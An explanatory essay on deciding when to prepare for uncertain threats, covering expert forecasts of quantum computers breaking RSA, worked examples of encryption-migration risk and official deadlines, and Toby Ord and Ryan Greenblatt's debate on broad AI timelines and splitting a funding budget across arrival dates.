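Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* surveyed 26 experts on when a quantum computer could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number within 24 hours. The average answer was a 28–49% chance within 10 years and a 51–70% chance within 15. In their 2024 report, the 10-year figure was 19–34%.

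These ranges understate how much the experts disagree. Each expert picked a band of probabilities, such as 30% to 70%, and the two ends of the published range come from reading the bands pessimistically or optimistically. Seven of the 26 put the chance within 10 years at 5% or less, and six put it above 70%.

In a review that shares the survey's title, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Ivezic (2026) warns against reading much into the rise. The number of experts surveyed fell from 37 to 26 in two years, so two or three people can noticeably move the average, and none of the 26 was based in China. But several results that appeared after the survey closed point to an earlier date. One design would need fewer than 100,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, under aggressive assumptions. Earlier estimates were just under a million in 2025 and 20 million in 2019.

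Expected dates for this machine have also slipped. In 2015 Mosca gave a one in seven chance of breaking 2,048-bit RSA by 2026 and an even chance by 2031. The experts' average estimate now reaches 50% somewhere between about 2036 and 2040. One person's forecast isn't strictly comparable with a panel's, but the slip is still a reason not to treat the latest figures as precise.

### A worked example

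The midpoints of the ranges are about 38% within 10 years and 60% within 15. If the chance within 5 years is 10%, a little below the 14% from the optimistic reading of the 2024 survey, straight lines between the points put the median at about year 13.

Suppose a company's messages must stay secret for 3 years and its migration will take 5. The total is 8 years, so anyone who used the median as $z$ would conclude that the company had nothing to worry about. But there is a 27% chance that the machine arrives within 8 years. The table shows the chance that someone who has copied a message could read it too early:

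| Message must stay secret for | Sent today | Sent just before a 5-year migration ends |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6% | 27% |
| 10 years | 38% | 60% |

The company should therefore move its longest-lived secrets first. Even a message sent today that must stay secret for 10 years has a 38% chance of becoming readable before then.

A faster migration helps more than in proportion to the time saved, because it protects the messages most at risk. If the company switches everything over at the end, the expected amount of exposed data, in years' worth of messages, is

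$$\int_x^{x+y}F(t)\,dt$$

For messages that must stay secret for 3 years, the exposure is 0.71 with a 5-year migration and 0.29 with a 3-year one. Cutting the migration time by 40% cuts the exposure by about 60%.

The company can use the same curve to decide whether to start now. Suppose the migration costs $10 million, and a leak of one year's messages would cost $5 million. Waiting a year would save about $0.3 million in interest at 3%, but another year of messages would then have a 30% chance of exposure, for an expected loss of about $1.5 million. The interest alone would justify waiting only if that chance were below 6%. The company might also wait if it expected the migration to become at least $1.2 million cheaper within the year.

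### The official dates

The US dates below come from Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), the UK date from the NCSC (the UK government's cyber security agency), the EU and Canadian dates from Ivezic, and Google's from MeriTalk.

| Who | What has to migrate | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US government | Secret-key exchange in the most sensitive civilian systems | End of 2030 |
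| European Union | Critical infrastructure | End of 2030 |
| United Kingdom | Highest-priority work | 1 January 2031 |
| US government | Digital signatures in the same sensitive systems | End of 2031 |
| Canada | High-priority federal systems | End of 2031 |
| US government | Remaining federal systems | 2035 |

The later US deadline for signatures makes some sense. A digital signature shows who issued something, such as a software update. Nobody can forge one with a quantum computer until such a machine exists, so $x$ is close to zero for most signatures. An encrypted message, by contrast, is at risk as soon as someone copies it.

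On the curve in the worked example, the machine has about a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 38% chance by the end of 2035. The risk to data sent in 2030 that must stay secret for ten years is higher than either figure, because the data needs protection until 2040.

The 2035 date may also be hard to meet. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, past changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from the first standards to full use. NIST, the US standards agency, published the first quantum-resistant standards in August 2024, so at the same pace the change would be complete between 2034 and 2044.

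*Quantum Horizon* (2026), which studies the threat to cryptocurrencies, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It estimates that a migration started promptly in 2026 would finish between 2029 and 2031, before even an optimistic 2035 date for the quantum computer. But comparing the migration with a single date leaves out the roughly one in ten chance that the computer arrives by the end of 2030.

At a briefing for congressional staff in November 2026, Ari Schwartz, who directs cybersecurity services at the law firm Venable, compared preparing for quantum computers to preparing for Y2K, when programmers had to fix software that couldn't handle the year 2000. Schwartz said that governments usually pay for security after an incident, which would be too late here. Unlike the date of Y2K, which everyone knew, the deadline for quantum computers could pass without anyone noticing. Most of the 22 experts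 who answered a question about secret research thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more.

### When the threat comes from somewhere else

Mosca's "any other relevant advance" matters because ordinary computers can break encryption too. In 2026, people used them to set new records for factoring smaller RSA numbers. A 2,048-bit key is far harder to factor, so the immediate danger is to systems that still use much shorter keys.

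On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), still urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to upgrade their encryption faster. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the NSA didn't name the companies or the vulnerable methods.

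Segal (2026), in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, argues that many people overreacted to the warning, and that it means there may be less time to migrate than expected. The warning raises the probability of an early arrival without showing that the technology has already arrived.

A forecaster can treat the threats as alternatives, since whichever arrives first breaks the encryption. If a breakthrough on ordinary computers has an independent 2% chance each year, the chance that someone could read the company's last messages too early rises from 27% to 38%.

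The replacement encryption could fail as well. Two days before the agencies' announcement, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the quantum-resistant standards. Independent cryptographers concluded that the attack would need far more computing power than existing ones, which are already impractical. The NCSC advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

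The NSA recommends "cryptographic agility", which means building systems so that their owners can quickly replace one encryption method with another. This shortens $y$ whichever method fails and whenever it does. Agility is hardest to achieve in equipment that has built-in encryption and stays in service for decades, so organisations often have to decide to prepare when they buy the equipment.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

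It is harder to prepare for advanced AI, because people disagree about which preparations would help as well as about the date. Toby Ord, whose essay *Broad Timelines* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026, argues that planners should prepare for the whole range of dates. Ord compares two forecasts:

| | Toby Ord | Daniel Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| What has to arrive | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks |
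| 10% chance reached | In 3 years | 2027 |
| Median | 2038 | 2030 |
| 90% chance reached | In 100 years | After 2050 |

Part of the gap between the medians may come from the different tests. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is well known for expecting AI early, yet his range covers more than two decades. He considers 2028 the most likely year but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord reads the forecast as a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next and 37% later. Someone who planned only for the median would prepare for the next term and ignore almost two thirds of the probability.

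Experts disagree about the date, and Ord points out that many of them also give a wide range of dates themselves. The disagreement matters less to someone who has studied the evidence closely and can explain why others are wrong. But the large shift between the two surveys of AI researchers described earlier suggests that confidence in a narrow range is often misplaced.

Ord also warns against using uncertainty as an excuse. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't plan as if it won't erupt just because that is more likely. Waiting for certainty is no better if it comes only when AI arrives, because only crude responses will be possible by then.

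Long projects can still be worthwhile. Ord thinks a book takes about five years to have much effect, including the time to write it, publish it and reach readers. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if AI were no concern. If readers needed another seven years to act on it, the book would keep only half that value, because year 12 is Ord's median for the arrival of transformative AI.

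Even a large discount may not change which option a person should choose, because their best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that a best option that takes 5 to 10 years to pay off would still be the best after the discount about half the time. Some long projects also grow. Giving What We Can, which Ord co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities, had more than 10,000 members by 2026.

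### The case for concentrating on early arrival

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with much of the essay but replied that most people should still focus on early arrival. One reason is how likely early arrival is. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. If the book would come too late whenever this happens within five years, its expected value is halved.

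Greenblatt also thinks that work aimed at early arrival achieves more, if its assumed date is right, than work aimed at late arrival does, because fewer people are working on the early case, the risks are greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. Greenblatt adds that such work usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival transfers less well to an early one.

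This last claim is open to question. Ord argues that the leading companies, governments and public mood could all be different by 2035, so plans built around today's conditions might no longer work. Another reader objected that AI companies use the same expectation of early arrival to justify pushing ahead. Greenblatt accepts that preparing for early arrival could have downsides if AI comes late, but expects them to be small.

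A rough research note by Forethought suggests that whether to prepare for an earlier or later date depends on whether someone is offering work or money. It estimates that a future in which people keep control of AI would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize power. If both dates were equally likely, someone should therefore prefer to prepare for 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of losing control by at least 30–50% more by doing so. The note finds this plausible for experienced researchers who can start immediately, but less plausible for funders, because new projects can't use large sums well within a year or two. Greenblatt's advice was mainly about where people should work, so it conflicts with the note less than it seems to.

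### Splitting a budget between dates

A funder can divide a budget by multiplying the probability of each range of dates by the value of the next dollar if AI arrives then. In the table below, the 20% is Ord's, the other probabilities roughly fit Ord's median, and the values are invented. Early preparation starts with the most value per dollar. In every row, the second $10 million achieves half as much as the first, the third achieves a third as much as the first, and so on.

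| AI arrives | Probability | Value of first $10 million if it arrives then | Expected value of first $10 million | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 20% | 30 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| In 5 to 15 years | 35% | 20 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| After 15 years | 45% | 10 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

A funder with $50 million should fund the five options with the largest expected values. That puts $20 million into preparing for early arrival, $20 million into the middle period and $10 million into late arrival, for a total expected value of 24. Early arrival gets 40% of the money although its probability is only 20%. Ord would call this hedging, which means giving early arrival somewhat more money than its probability alone would justify, because we are least prepared for it.

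Spending all $50 million as if one date were certain would yield much less than splitting it. Putting it all into early arrival would yield 13.7, and putting it all into late arrival, the most likely case, would yield 10.3. The exact split matters much less than whether the money is split. Spending $10 million on early arrival and $20 million on each of the other two cases would still yield about 23.

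Different probabilities can change the split a lot. If early arrival has a 50% chance, as in Greenblatt's forecast, and the middle and late periods have 30% and 20%, the funder should spend $40 million preparing for early arrival, $10 million preparing for the middle period and nothing on late arrival.

Hedging between dates also differs from minimising regret, which the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists as a mistake. Regret is the gap between what a plan achieves and what the best plan for the actual date would have achieved. In the example above, the plan with the smallest worst-case regret spends $30 million on preparing for early arrival and $20 million on the middle period. It spends nothing on late arrival, which has a 45% chance, because worst-case regret doesn't depend on probability. The expected value falls from 24 to 21.5.

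Splitting the money is worthwhile because each extra $10 million spent on the same case achieves less than the one before. Uncertainty about the date isn't enough to justify it. A funder with only $10 million should put all of it into the middle period, where it is worth 7.0, compared with 6.0 for early arrival. This choice could change if Greenblatt is right about transfer. Suppose work on early arrival also achieved a tenth as much in the other two periods as work designed for them, and work on the middle period didn't transfer at all. Early arrival would then be worth 7.15, slightly more than the middle period.

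The best choice also depends on what other funders have done. If they have already put $40 million into early arrival and $10 million into the middle period, the next $10 million is worth 1.2 on early arrival, 3.5 on the middle period and 4.5 on late arrival. A small funder should then put everything into late arrival, which is a bet for that funder but makes the field better hedged. Ord suspects that people already working on AI risk may be betting on early arrival rather than hedging, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to know how all their effort is divided.
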